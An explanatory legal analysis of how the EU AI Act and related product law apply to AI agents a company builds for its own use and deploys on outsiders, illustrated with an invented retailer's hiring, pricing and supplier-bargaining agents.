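# Accountability for AI agents that companies use on outsiders but do not sell

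## What does it mean to use an AI agent on outsiders without selling it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through actions, such as sending offers, rejecting applications or changing prices, with limited human direction. Companies use such agents on outsiders. An outsider is anyone outside the company whom the agent affects, whether a customer, a job applicant, a member of the public or a counterparty (the person or business on the other side of a deal). Employees are not outsiders. The outsider neither chose nor bought the agent, and often nobody bought it because the company built it for its own use.

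That last fact causes a legal difficulty. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, takes much of its vocabulary from the Union's older product law, according to *Actors*, a guide to the roles in the Act by the Austrian regulator RTR. Product law mostly begins to apply when someone places a product on the market, and an agent that never leaves its maker doesn't reach a market.

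The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines the two roles in the Act that matter most here. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then, under its own name, either markets the system or puts it into service. Anyone who uses a system under their own authority is a deployer. One company can be both. US state laws also use the word "deployer", but with their own definitions.

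The phrase "limited human direction" needs some care. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) separates two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers use the word for a system that operates without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law, which no current AI system can do. The paper argues that mixing the two meanings draws attention away from the people who set the permissions, designed the training and authorised the deployment. "The agent rejected her" is therefore shorthand for something a company arranged.

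Software that only produces a score belongs in this subject whenever its output triggers a rejection or a price change. Suppose a program gives every job applicant a number from 0 to 100. On its own, the program is hardly an agent. But if everyone below 60 automatically receives a rejection email at midnight, and no recruiter looks first, the applicant is in the same position as if a more elaborate agent had written the email. The AI Act's definition of an AI system is wide enough for both, since it covers "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence an environment. A definition that excluded scoring tools would also be easy to evade, because a company could split its agent into a model that scores and a short script that acts. The case for including a scoring tool is weaker when a recruiter weighs the score against other things, although a recruiter who has 900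 applications and never departs from the ranking adds very little.

### A retailer with three agents

Larkfield, an invented retailer, sells furniture and household goods in shops and online in the EU and the United States. It runs three AI agents. The first screens applicants for shop and warehouse jobs and rejects the weaker ones without involving a recruiter. The second sets individual prices, so two shoppers looking at the same lamp may see different discounts depending on what each has browsed and bought. The third bargains with suppliers by email over price, quantity and delivery, and closes small contracts within limits that Larkfield's buyers have set.

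Larkfield could get each agent in any of three ways. Its engineers might build the agent in-house. They might rent a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) from an AI developer and add their own instructions, data and connections to Larkfield's systems. Or Larkfield might buy a finished agent from a vendor.

| Origin | Who makes the agent | What changes hands | Usual roles under the EU AI Act |
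|---|---|---|---|
| Built in-house | Larkfield | Nothing | Larkfield is provider and deployer |
| Assembled from a rented model | Larkfield, on another company's model | Access to the model, but no finished agent | Larkfield is provider and deployer; the developer is provider of the model |
| Bought finished | The vendor | The finished agent | The vendor is provider, Larkfield deployer |

An applicant, shopper or supplier usually cannot tell which row applies, and the row can change. Larger organisations have begun to rethink which systems to buy and which to build in-house, according to ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*, an article on a McKinsey survey.

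The middle row is the least familiar. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a theory of what happens when companies assemble agents from outside components. A company can move work to a supplier quite easily, but it often can't transfer responsibility for the result, so it still has to stand behind the output it uses. The paper also describes "rule debt". For example, a rule for ranking suppliers once sat in purchasing software with an approval step and an audit log. In an agent, it may be a sentence in the instructions, with no formal owner, version history or record of tests. The paper illustrates its theory but does not measure how common this is. If a small supplier later asks Larkfield why the agent pushed it to accept payment after ninety days, Larkfield may have no record of who wrote that rule or when.

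### Why product law starts from the market

Part of the answer lies in the history of EU product rules. The standard account of these rules is the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), which is guidance and does not bind the courts. The first directives aimed to remove barriers to trade in goods, and in 1985 the member states' ministers agreed that such legislation should set only the essential requirements that products had to meet to move freely between countries. Rules like these naturally apply to goods that someone is trying to sell.

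Making a product available means supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. The Commission explains that this requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in a finished product. Sales, loans, leases and gifts all qualify. Placing a product on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time. This applies to each individual item, so the thousandth kettle off the line is placed on the market separately from the first, however old the design.

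Putting into service is a different event, the first use of the product in the Union by its end user for its intended purpose. Only some product laws treat it as the event that makes them apply. When an employer gives a machine to its staff, their first use of it counts as putting it into service.

The Commission calls placing on the market "the most decisive point in time" for these laws, and a sale helps a regulator in several ways. It identifies a responsible maker, whose name and address go on the product. It also sets a deadline by which the manufacturer must have designed the product to the legal requirements, assessed its risks and conformity, signed a declaration and compiled a technical file. Finally, a sale involves a buyer, who cannot see inside the product and needs protection, but also has some power. If goods do not match the contract, a consumer can ask the seller for a repair,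 a replacement or a lower price.

Own use means that a company uses a product it has made or had made. Under the EU's Blue Guide, a product that someone manufactures for their own use does not count as placed on the market unless the particular law covers own use. Some laws do, including those on machinery, measuring instruments and civil explosives, because products made for own use can still cause harm. For example, a press that a factory builds for itself can crush a hand just as a bought one can. However, Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) notes that one of the guide's examples, about a company supplying its own employees, appears to conflict with the own-use exception.

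The AI Act is like the machinery laws on this point. Its definition of putting into service includes supply "for own use", so the lack of a sale does not by itself take Larkfield's agents outside the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change that wording when it amended the Act in July 2026.

### What goes missing when maker and user are one firm

If Larkfield builds its screening agent in-house, it is still responsible as the maker. In one respect, this is simpler than a long supply chain, because Larkfield can't blame a vendor. But there is also no buyer to receive instructions, ask for test results or complain when the agent does less than advertised.

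Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The system's risk class depends on this purpose. A vendor that advertises a tool for rejecting job applicants makes that purpose public. Larkfield has no sales materials because it doesn't sell its agent. It records the agent's purpose only internally, if at all, so outsiders have no stated purpose to compare with what the agent does.

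It also becomes harder to tell when checks are due. A delivery leaves a contract, an invoice and a date, while the first use of an internal agent may leave only an entry in a log that Larkfield controls. The agent also changes after that day, when an engineer edits the instructions or the developer of the rented model replaces it with a newer one. For physical goods and their software, the Blue Guide treats a changed item as a new product, with new checks, if the change alters the original function, performance or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. But the rule again takes effect when someone makes the changed product available or, where the law covers it, puts it into service. With an internal agent, only Larkfield is in a position to notice that this has happened.

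The most important loss is protection for the person at risk. Product law ordinarily protects the buyer or someone close to the buyer, such as a family member or an employee, but a rejected applicant is neither the agent's maker nor its user. This is still true if Larkfield buys the agent from a vendor. Larkfield would then have a customer's rights, but it wants a short list of adequate candidates quickly and cheaply, and it will rarely find out that the agent turned away a good one. Its complaints to the vendor will be about speed and price. With individual pricing, Larkfield's interests and the shopper's are directly opposed, since Larkfield wants the agent to find the most a shopper will pay.

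Traditional product law also places few demands on the firm that uses a product. According to the Blue Guide, end users have no duties under these laws, and other rules, often national ones, govern what they do with the product. The AI Act does give deployers duties, but it gives outsiders no comparable role. RTR notes that users and "affected" persons appear in the Act but are not among its actors. The European Parliament's draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined an affected person as a natural person or group subject to an AI system or otherwise affected by one. Article 3 of the Act as adopted in 2024 has no such definition and mentions affected persons only in passing, in the definition of AI literacy. Even the draft definition would probably have excluded many of Larkfield's suppliers, because they are companies.

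A law can start from an agent's first use instead of its sale, and some laws start from a decision about a person. But a legislator who doesn't start from a sale has to replace what a sale provides, above all a party with a reason to check the agent.

### Scope, duty and remedy

People who complain that "the law does not cover this" can mean quite different things. Medsker and Virmani use "accountability vacuum" for a condition in which the capabilities of AI systems exceed the means of both attributing responsibility and repairing harm. They trace it to causes spread over many actors, machines that act faster than people can intervene, and missing legal and ethical norms. This is a reasonable diagnosis of the whole problem, but it groups together failures that need different remedies.

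A scope gap exists where the law does not apply. For example, a safety statute might cover only AI systems placed on the market. Larkfield, which builds its pricing agent in-house and offers it to nobody, would have no duties under that statute, while a vendor that sold an identical agent to a rival shop would have to comply in full.

With a duty gap, the law applies but requires nothing that protects the outsider. Suppose a second statute covers every AI system from its first use, but requires testing, record-keeping and human review only for listed sensitive uses, which don't include bargaining with suppliers. The statute would then cover Larkfield's bargaining agent without protecting the upholstery workshop it negotiates with.

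A remedy gap exists when the law protects outsiders but they have no practical way to use that protection. Suppose the law forbids unfair screening and requires Larkfield to test for it. Larkfield tells an applicant only that it has gone ahead with other candidates. She does not know that software made the choice, she cannot see her score, and her lost chance at the job is worth too little for a lawyer to take the case.

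Where an agent comes from mainly affects the scope of the law. If Larkfield bought its screening agent from a vendor, the first statute would apply to the vendor, but the applicant might still be unable to do anything. Extending the law to companies' own use of agents would therefore close one gap and could leave the other two unchanged.

### How widely companies use agents on outsiders

A company uses an AI agent on outsiders when the agent's output changes what an outsider gets, such as an answer, a price, an offer or a refusal. Much of what companies do with AI falls outside this subject. An agent that writes code for Larkfield's stock system or searches its internal documents may use the same technology as the bargaining agent, but its mistakes affect the firm first. A forecast of how many chairs Larkfield will sell in March is also internal, but an agent that uses the forecast to cut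 a supplier's order is acting on an outsider.

Surveys seldom make this distinction, and most count AI of any kind, not agents. The best official numbers for the United States come from the Census Bureau. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which drew on about 117,000 responses at a response rate of around 10 percent, estimates that roughly 18 percent of firms use AI, with retail among the lagging sectors. It puts the share at 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Comparisons with earlier years are risky because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the EU, 20 percent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points from 2024, according to Eurostat figures in The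 Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

AI agents in the strict sense are spreading fastest in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Most of this seems to be internal work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports from the same survey that respondents were most often scaling agents in IT (12 percent), knowledge management (11 percent) and software engineering (10 percent).

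Hiring is the best documented of Larkfield's three uses, but the figures differ widely. SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27 percent of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39 percent (60 percent of the largest) used it somewhere in human resources. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026) lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports the much higher figure in its title from a poll of hiring managers, 65 percent of whom said that AI rejects applicants before any human review.

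The two surveys asked different questions of different respondents. A hiring manager who pastes a résumé into a chatbot may count as a user in one survey and not in the other. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* attributes the higher figure to MyPerfectResume, a résumé company that stands to gain from worried applicants. SHRM's number is the safer guide to how many organisations use AI in recruiting. A survey of nearly 1,400 workers, described by HR Dive, offers some evidence on how often the software's output leads to a rejection. Among companies using AI in hiring, 35 percent rejected candidates on its recommendation at any stage, and another 39 percent did so only at the initial stages. A person may still review a recommendation, so these rejections were not necessarily automatic. Recruiting Headlines' *New Research Finds Candidates Are Outpacing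 Employers in AI Adoption* reports research by the firm Aptitude Research in which a combined 46 percent of companies were using AI agents in recruitment or planning to.

The only available measure of AI use in pricing is a rough one, the share of firms that use AI in sales and marketing. Bonney and colleagues found that 52 percent of US firms that use AI use it for this purpose, or about 9 percent of all US firms. IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* cites a Eurostat figure of just over 34 percent of AI-using companies in the EU. Both figures include shops that only have AI write their advertisements as well as shops that let an agent set a different price for each customer, so they are at best an upper limit on AI pricing within sales and marketing.

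Few companies appear to use AI agents to bargain, but many appear interested. In a survey of 240 senior procurement leaders in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region, 82 percent were open to AI agents negotiating purchases for them and 6 percent already had agents doing so. The survey is vendor-funded and comes from Zycus, which sells procurement software, so the 82 percent figure may be too high. The 6 percent figure is easier to believe, because a vendor has little reason to understate use and because sourcing was among the functions where the Census respondents were least likely to use AI of any kind.

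## Does the EU AI Act cover AI a company builds for its own use?

The AI Act very probably covers an AI system that a company builds and uses itself, because the Act defines putting a system into service to include supply "for own use". It is less clear whether the Act covers a general-purpose model built and used this way, since it covers such models only when someone places them on the market. No court has yet ruled on either point, so the answer has to come from the Act's wording, the European Commission's guidance and commentators.

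### From the definitions to the in-house builder

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* lists who the Act applies to, and four entries matter to a company like Larkfield. Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, wherever they are based. Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the Union. Point (c) covers providers and deployers in other countries if someone uses the system's output in the Union. Point (g) covers affected persons located in the Union. The July 2026 amendment changed other parts of the article but not these four points.

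Suppose Larkfield's engineers build the screening agent for its shops in Lyon. Larkfield has developed the agent, so it meets the first part of the definition of a provider. Because it has not offered the agent to anyone, it is a provider only if it has put the agent into service under its own name or trademark. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either "directly to the deployer" or for the company's own use in the Union, and for its intended purpose.

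The definition uses the word "supply", which the Act does not define and which ordinarily means providing something to someone else. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, infers from related EU laws that "supply" means making available. On that reading, Larkfield supplies the agent when its engineers give the recruitment department access. The definition's structure supports this reading, because "directly to the deployer" already covers delivery to a separate user, so "or for own use" would add nothing unless a company could supply itself.

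A company that wanted to avoid being a provider could base its argument on two other phrases. One is "intended purpose", which depends on the provider's own documents. If Larkfield wrote nothing down, it might claim that the agent has no intended purpose and that nobody ever put it into service. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would reward companies for keeping no records. Pistillo thinks that if a provider meant to use a system internally, that use is arguably the system's intended purpose.

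The other phrase is "under its own name or trademark". Companies seldom brand their internal tools. PYMNTS's *Prohibited practices under the AI Act* points out that this phrase limits who counts as a provider, and argues that the Act's bans, in Article 5, apply more broadly because they don't repeat it. Larkfield could argue that an unbranded agent has no provider, but this reading would again leave "own use" with almost nothing to cover. It also fits the facts badly, because the applicant in Lyon receives a rejection with Larkfield's name at the bottom.

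Larkfield is also a deployer, because the definition of that role applies regardless of who built the system. So even if Larkfield won the argument about its name, the Act would still apply to it under point (b). It would have fewer obligations, though, because providers carry most of them, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024) explains.

The Commission takes the same view. Its 2025 guidance on prohibited practices treats "putting into service" as covering in-house development and deployment, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* and Freshfields. The guidance concerns only the bans in Article 5, but it interprets a definition that applies throughout the Act.

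Whether Larkfield writes the whole agent or builds it on another company's model makes little difference to its role under the Act. The Act uses the term "downstream provider" for the provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether the model is its own or another company's. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists creating an agent to sift CVs alongside rebranding or substantially modifying someone else's high-risk system, two steps by which a user takes on the provider's role. Larkfield remains solely a deployer only if it buys a finished agent and leaves it essentially unchanged.

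### Agents that run from abroad

If Larkfield ran its agents from an office in Ohio but recruiters in Lyon used the screening agent, the Act would still apply, because this is own use in the Union. If staff in Ohio used the agent and sent only the list of rejected candidates to Lyon, point (c) would be relevant. The Act's recitals count predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as output, and the Lyon shop would be using the decisions.

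The bargaining agent is a harder case. Suppose it negotiates from Ohio with a workshop in Poland over chairs for stores in Texas. Its emails arrive in Poland, but Larkfield uses the resulting contract in Texas. It is unclear whether the workshop "uses" an offer by reading and answering it, because the Act does not define the word. A court that cared most about protecting people in the Union might decide that it does, although the ordinary meaning of "use" suggests otherwise.

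Point (g) brings affected persons within the scope of the Act but gives them no claim, so it does not solve the workshop's problem either. An applicant or supplier would need to rely on a right in another article, and a supplier that is a company may not even count as an affected person.

### Can internal use be "placing on the market"?

Pistillo finds four ways the Act might cover a system that its maker keeps in-house. Three rest on the wording already discussed: own use under point (a), use by a deployer under point (b) and output from abroad under point (c). The fourth, which is bolder, treats internal use as a form of placing on the market.

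Under the Act, placing a system on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The Act does not define that phrase, so Pistillo borrows the definition in the EU's deforestation regulation, which includes use in the trader's own business. Pistillo argues that if this definition applies and supply means making a system available, a company places a system on the market when it gives its own staff access to it for work.

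Pistillo himself doubts that this reading respects the natural meaning of the words. It would leave putting into service with almost no separate role, since the two terms would differ only for uses outside business. One definition also refers to use "on the Union market", while the other refers simply to use "in the Union". Under the Commission's Blue Guide, making available is expected to involve at least two persons and normally excludes own use. The guide's example about a manufacturer's own employees does favour the wide reading, but it is only one example, and Cooley found it hard to reconcile with the rest of the guide. For AI systems, the wide reading is also unnecessary, because the definition of putting into service already includes own use.

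Despite these routes, Pistillo calls the application of the Act to internal systems an open question. He is writing about AI developers, which use new models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, and increasingly use them to build the next ones. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the first version of his analysis, stresses that the Act, unlike a California statute, does not expressly mention internal deployment. That is a fair reason for caution about applying the Act to a research model that only its developer's engineers use.

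There is less doubt that the Act covers an agent a company builds to reject applicants. The Act includes the words "for own use", the Commission reads them as covering in-house systems, and the company is a deployer either way. A court would still have to decide what counts as supply within one company, when use takes place "in the Union", and whether an internal tool without a brand can have a provider.

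### Research and testing

A company might invoke two of the Act's exclusions for an internal system. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone "specifically developed" them and put them into service. Pistillo reads "sole" as ruling out a system with a second purpose, and "specifically" as ruling out a general tool that researchers happen to use. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which loses its exemption once the company puts the resulting system into service.

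The Act does not say where scientific research ends and product research begins, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. He draws two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose. A model that researchers train with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would count as scientific research under both tests.

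Neither test is reliable. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on a huge scale, as Pistillo concedes. Purpose is also hard to judge, because general findings about how models learn may later go into products. A company that wanted a wider exemption could also point to the EU's data protection regulation, whose recitals count technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. But even a broad reading of the exemption would not help Larkfield. If it gives shoppers random discounts to learn how demand responds, it does so to set prices, even if its data scientists later publish the results.

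Article 2(8) is more useful to an ordinary company. It excludes research, testing and development done before a system is placed on the market or put into service. The Act therefore does not apply if Larkfield runs its screening agent on last year's applications and keeps the results on a test server. Pistillo points out that the exclusion fits the rest of Article 2, because it covers the period before any deployment, internal or external. It is less clear how much of the training process the exclusion covers for developers of large models.

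The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". If Larkfield calls its first three months in Lyon a pilot, and the agent rejects real applicants during that time, the company is not exempt. Under the Act's definition, a real-world test does not count as putting the system into service if it meets all the conditions in Article 57, which covers supervised trials, or Article 60, which covers testing outside them. A related definition covers informed consent, which applicants in an unannounced pilot will not have given. A pilot that does not meet the conditions is likely to count as an ordinary first use.

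Before fully deploying an agent, companies often let it score live applications while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. This trial doesn't affect anyone's chances, but it might well count as real-world testing, because the definition depends on whether testing takes place outside a laboratory or simulation, not on whether it has consequences for applicants.

### General-purpose models

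A general-purpose model becomes part of an AI system only when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. Article 2 covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place the models on the market. On this wording alone, an AI developer that trained a model and used it only internally would have duties for the system around the model but none for the model itself.

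Recital 97 of the EU AI Act closes most of that gap. A model counts as placed on the market if its maker builds it into its own system and then makes that system available on the market or puts it into service. Using a system internally counts as putting it into service, so the rules for models also apply to an AI developer that screens job applicants with its own model. As Pistillo notes, a model usually has to be part of a system to be of much use, so few internal models would fall outside the rules.

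The argument's weak point is that this rule appears in a recital, and recitals explain a law but do not themselves impose duties. Under the case law Pistillo cites, a recital can help interpret a legal rule but cannot depart from it. A supporter of the rule could say that recital 97 only clarifies what placing a model on the market means. An opponent could answer that Article 2 deliberately left "putting into service" out of the rule for models and that a recital cannot add it. Pistillo replies that this result would be perverse, because the Act would cover a simple in-house system but not the more capable models. He acknowledges in a note, however, that lighter treatment of models might be consistent with the rest of the Act, which already sets lighter duties for models than for systems.

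Larkfield will rarely be the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the developer that first makes the model available to others in the Union as its provider. A company that builds a system on the model is responsible for the system. Further training a rented model rarely changes this. The Commission suggests a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If a company cannot find out or estimate that figure, and the model is one of those the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications might reach the threshold.

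Suppose a developer outside the Union has clearly and unequivocally excluded the use of its model on the Union market, and Larkfield builds its bargaining agent on the model anyway. According to the guidelines, Larkfield becomes the provider of the model as soon as it puts the agent into service in the Union. It would then have to document the model's training, even though the developer trained it.

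Even where these rules apply, they do little for outsiders. The basic duties listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ* are to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. The applicant in Lyon would not learn from any of this why the agent turned her down.

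### The exception for purely internal processes

Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model from the duties for models when the company uses it for "purely internal processes". The exception applies only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect the rights of natural persons.

The Commission's guidelines go further than the recital by listing internal use itself as an example of placing a model on the market, if the process is essential to what a company offers third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. In the recital, the model counts as placed on the market because its maker has built it into a system, and those two conditions only limit an exception. The Commission also says its examples should be read in line with the Blue Guide, but this one seems hard to reconcile with it, because under the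 Blue Guide own use normally isn't placing on the market.

These guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that prefers the narrower reading must be ready to defend it in court.

Larkfield's agents illustrate how the two conditions might work. The example assumes, though it is very unlikely, that the retailer has trained its own general-purpose model and built all three agents on it.

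| Agent | Essential to a product or service for third parties? | Affects the rights of natural persons? | Exception available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening applicants | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Setting individual prices | Probably | Probably | Very unlikely |
| Bargaining over stock for resale | Probably | Only if the supplier is a person | Unlikely |
| Bargaining over office supplies | Probably not | Only if the supplier is a person | Possibly |

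"Essential" could describe the process or the way a company carries it out. A shop cannot sell a lamp without a price, so pricing is essential to its service. But it could put the same price on every lamp, so individual pricing is not essential. The recital refers to essential processes, which favours the first, broader reading. The same doubt is weaker for hiring, because shops need staff, although an applicant might argue that shops don't need to choose them in this way.

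The condition about rights is enough on its own to settle the screening case. Applicants to Larkfield have rights to equal treatment and to the protection of their personal data, even though they have no right to a job there. But the word "affected" is ambiguous. If it means infringed, Larkfield could not know whether the exception applied until somebody had proved discrimination. If it means that the use involves a right in any way, no agent that handles a named person's data could qualify for the exception. The sensible reading is probably that an agent affects a person's rights when it makes or influences a decision about them in a matter where they have legal rights, whether or not the decision is lawful.

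Suppliers have the weakest case for coverage. Most are companies, so an agent that pressures them does not affect the rights of natural persons. A self-employed upholsterer has such rights, but a limited company doing the same work does not. A supplier company's best argument is that buying stock is essential to selling furniture. That argument is weak for a firm that sells printer paper to Larkfield, but the firm could argue instead that a process that sends offers to outsiders is hardly "purely internal". The same argument applies to rejection emails and price quotes. Neither the recital nor the guidelines settle how strictly to read "purely".

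Both conditions depend on how a company's use of a model affects other people, regardless of whether the model is sold. This is unusual in a law that otherwise starts from products and their makers. One awkward result is that the same model may fall under the exception in one department and outside it in another, and its status may change when the purchasing department takes on a supplier who is a sole trader. Product rules usually avoid such shifts by fixing duties at a single moment.

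The exception is also limited to the duties for models, so the system built on the model remains subject to its own rules. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, which appears to exclude the most capable models from the exception. On the strongest reading, those obligations would apply even to a model that nobody had placed on the market, though a recital is again a weak basis for going beyond Article 2.

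### How machinery and hospital devices compare

Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds an AI system for its own use is a provider, and having no customers does not reduce its duties. The Act follows the pattern of the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes machinery and either markets it or puts it into service for their own use. A factory that builds its own press must therefore meet the same safety requirements as if it sold the press.

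The two laws have since diverged on AI that is part of a machine. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the amendment of July 2026 exempted products under the Machinery Regulation from the direct application of the AI Act. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery rules. A warehouse robot that Larkfield built for itself would fall mainly under those rules. They would not help an applicant or a supplier, because machinery law protects people from physical harm.

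The rules differ for medical devices that hospitals make for their own use. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, these devices count as put into service and must meet the general safety and performance requirements. Most of the regulation's other requirements don't apply if the hospital doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity, has an appropriate quality management system, and publishes a declaration about the device. To qualify, it must also justify in its documentation that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level.

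The patient did not buy or choose the device, just as Larkfield's applicant did not buy or choose the agent. The hospital rules waive some of the formal checks, but in return the hospital must justify building the device and disclose publicly that it exists. The AI Act does not require a company to explain why it built an agent in-house when it could have bought one. If it applied the hospital test, Larkfield could not rely on cost alone and would have to show a need that the market does not meet.

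The hospital rules would not transfer easily, however, because they exclude devices made on an industrial scale. That limit makes sense for a workshop producing a few dozen implants, but Larkfield makes only one copy of its screening agent, which might reject 40,000 people a year.

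## Which agents does the EU AI Act leave almost without duties?

The EU AI Act imposes almost no duties for an agent that sets ordinary retail prices or bargains with supplier companies. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and neither use is on the high-risk list. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but the duties for such agents start only on 2 December 2027 and may never apply to one already in service by then.

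### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk in two situations. The first is when it is in a regulated product, such as a medical device, that an outside body has to check. The second is when it is a stand-alone system whose intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. All three of Larkfield's agents are stand-alone systems, so the second situation is the relevant one for them.

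The annex covers only particular uses within each of these areas. For example, an assistant that explains company policies to new staff is used in employment but is not high-risk, because it doesn't affect who gets the job. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list of uses is exhaustive, so an unlisted system is not covered even if it does serious harm.

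The Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. Comments closed on 23 July, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Even the final version will not bind the courts, but the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act will probably start from it.

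Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does only one of four limited things:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, without replacing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- preparing for an assessment

The Commission reads these exceptions narrowly because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights. It adds that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. In hiring, software that confirms a lawyer's bar membership, books interviews or files CVs in a searchable database could qualify, but software that scores or ranks the CVs could not.

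No exemption covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Larkfield's screening agent profiles every applicant, so Larkfield cannot exempt it.

### Human review, general tools and linked agents

A company cannot avoid high-risk status by adding a human reviewer. The Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change what a system is for, and that human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status. Its examples include a tool that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels some of them "high risk". Recruiters formally review the results, but the label may lower an applicant's priority before anyone reads the application.

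The treatment of general-purpose tools is more contestable. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the tool's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the tool sorting CVs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption that broadly marketed tools have high-risk purposes, and warns that providers may find it hard to exclude those purposes.

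A provider could object that the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose. The draft blurs this distinction by giving weight to uses that are feasible and foreseeable. The objection is weak for a vendor that advertises a tool for every department, because hiring is then one of the uses it has specified.

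The same reasoning could apply to a tool that nobody sells. Suppose Larkfield builds a general office assistant on a rented model and describes it in the technical documentation as suitable for "any office task". On the Commission's reading, Larkfield has probably put a high-risk system into service, even if it never thought about recruitment. To avoid this, it would need to clearly exclude hiring in all its documents and instructions.

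The draft also covers companies that divide a task among several agents. Suppose Larkfield uses one agent to turn CVs into tables, another to compare them with the job description and a third to send the rejections. The Commission would treat all three as a single system because together they materially influence a decision about a person, even though the agent that makes the tables looks like an exempt procedural tool on its own. The draft expressly includes agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions. An interview scheduler could stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and plays no part in choosing candidates.

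This rule makes the list harder to evade but doesn't add anything to it. The test is still the purpose the agents serve together, not each agent's tools and permissions, so ten linked agents that set the price of a lamp remain off the list.

### Testing the retailer's agents

The screening agent is easy to classify, because Annex III lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. According to the Commission, such a system is covered if it appreciably influences the decision about who gets the job, for example by producing a shortlist, even if it does not make that decision itself.

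The only pricing systems that Annex III lists are those for life and health insurance. The Commission confirms that this entry does not cover home and car insurance, and no entry covers retail prices. Annex III also lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or produce credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. That entry covers a single system that both checks creditworthiness and prices the credit, but not a separate system that sets the price, even if it uses another system's score.

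Larkfield's pricing agent could therefore become high-risk if the shop let customers pay for a sofa over twelve months and the agent both checked whether they could afford it and set the interest. The Commission limits the credit entry to essential services, which include loans and credit in general but not "special loans" for things like leisure and travel. Credit for furniture is somewhere in between, although a bed is closer to a necessity than a holiday is. Larkfield would have to show the authority that its system served only non-essential purposes.

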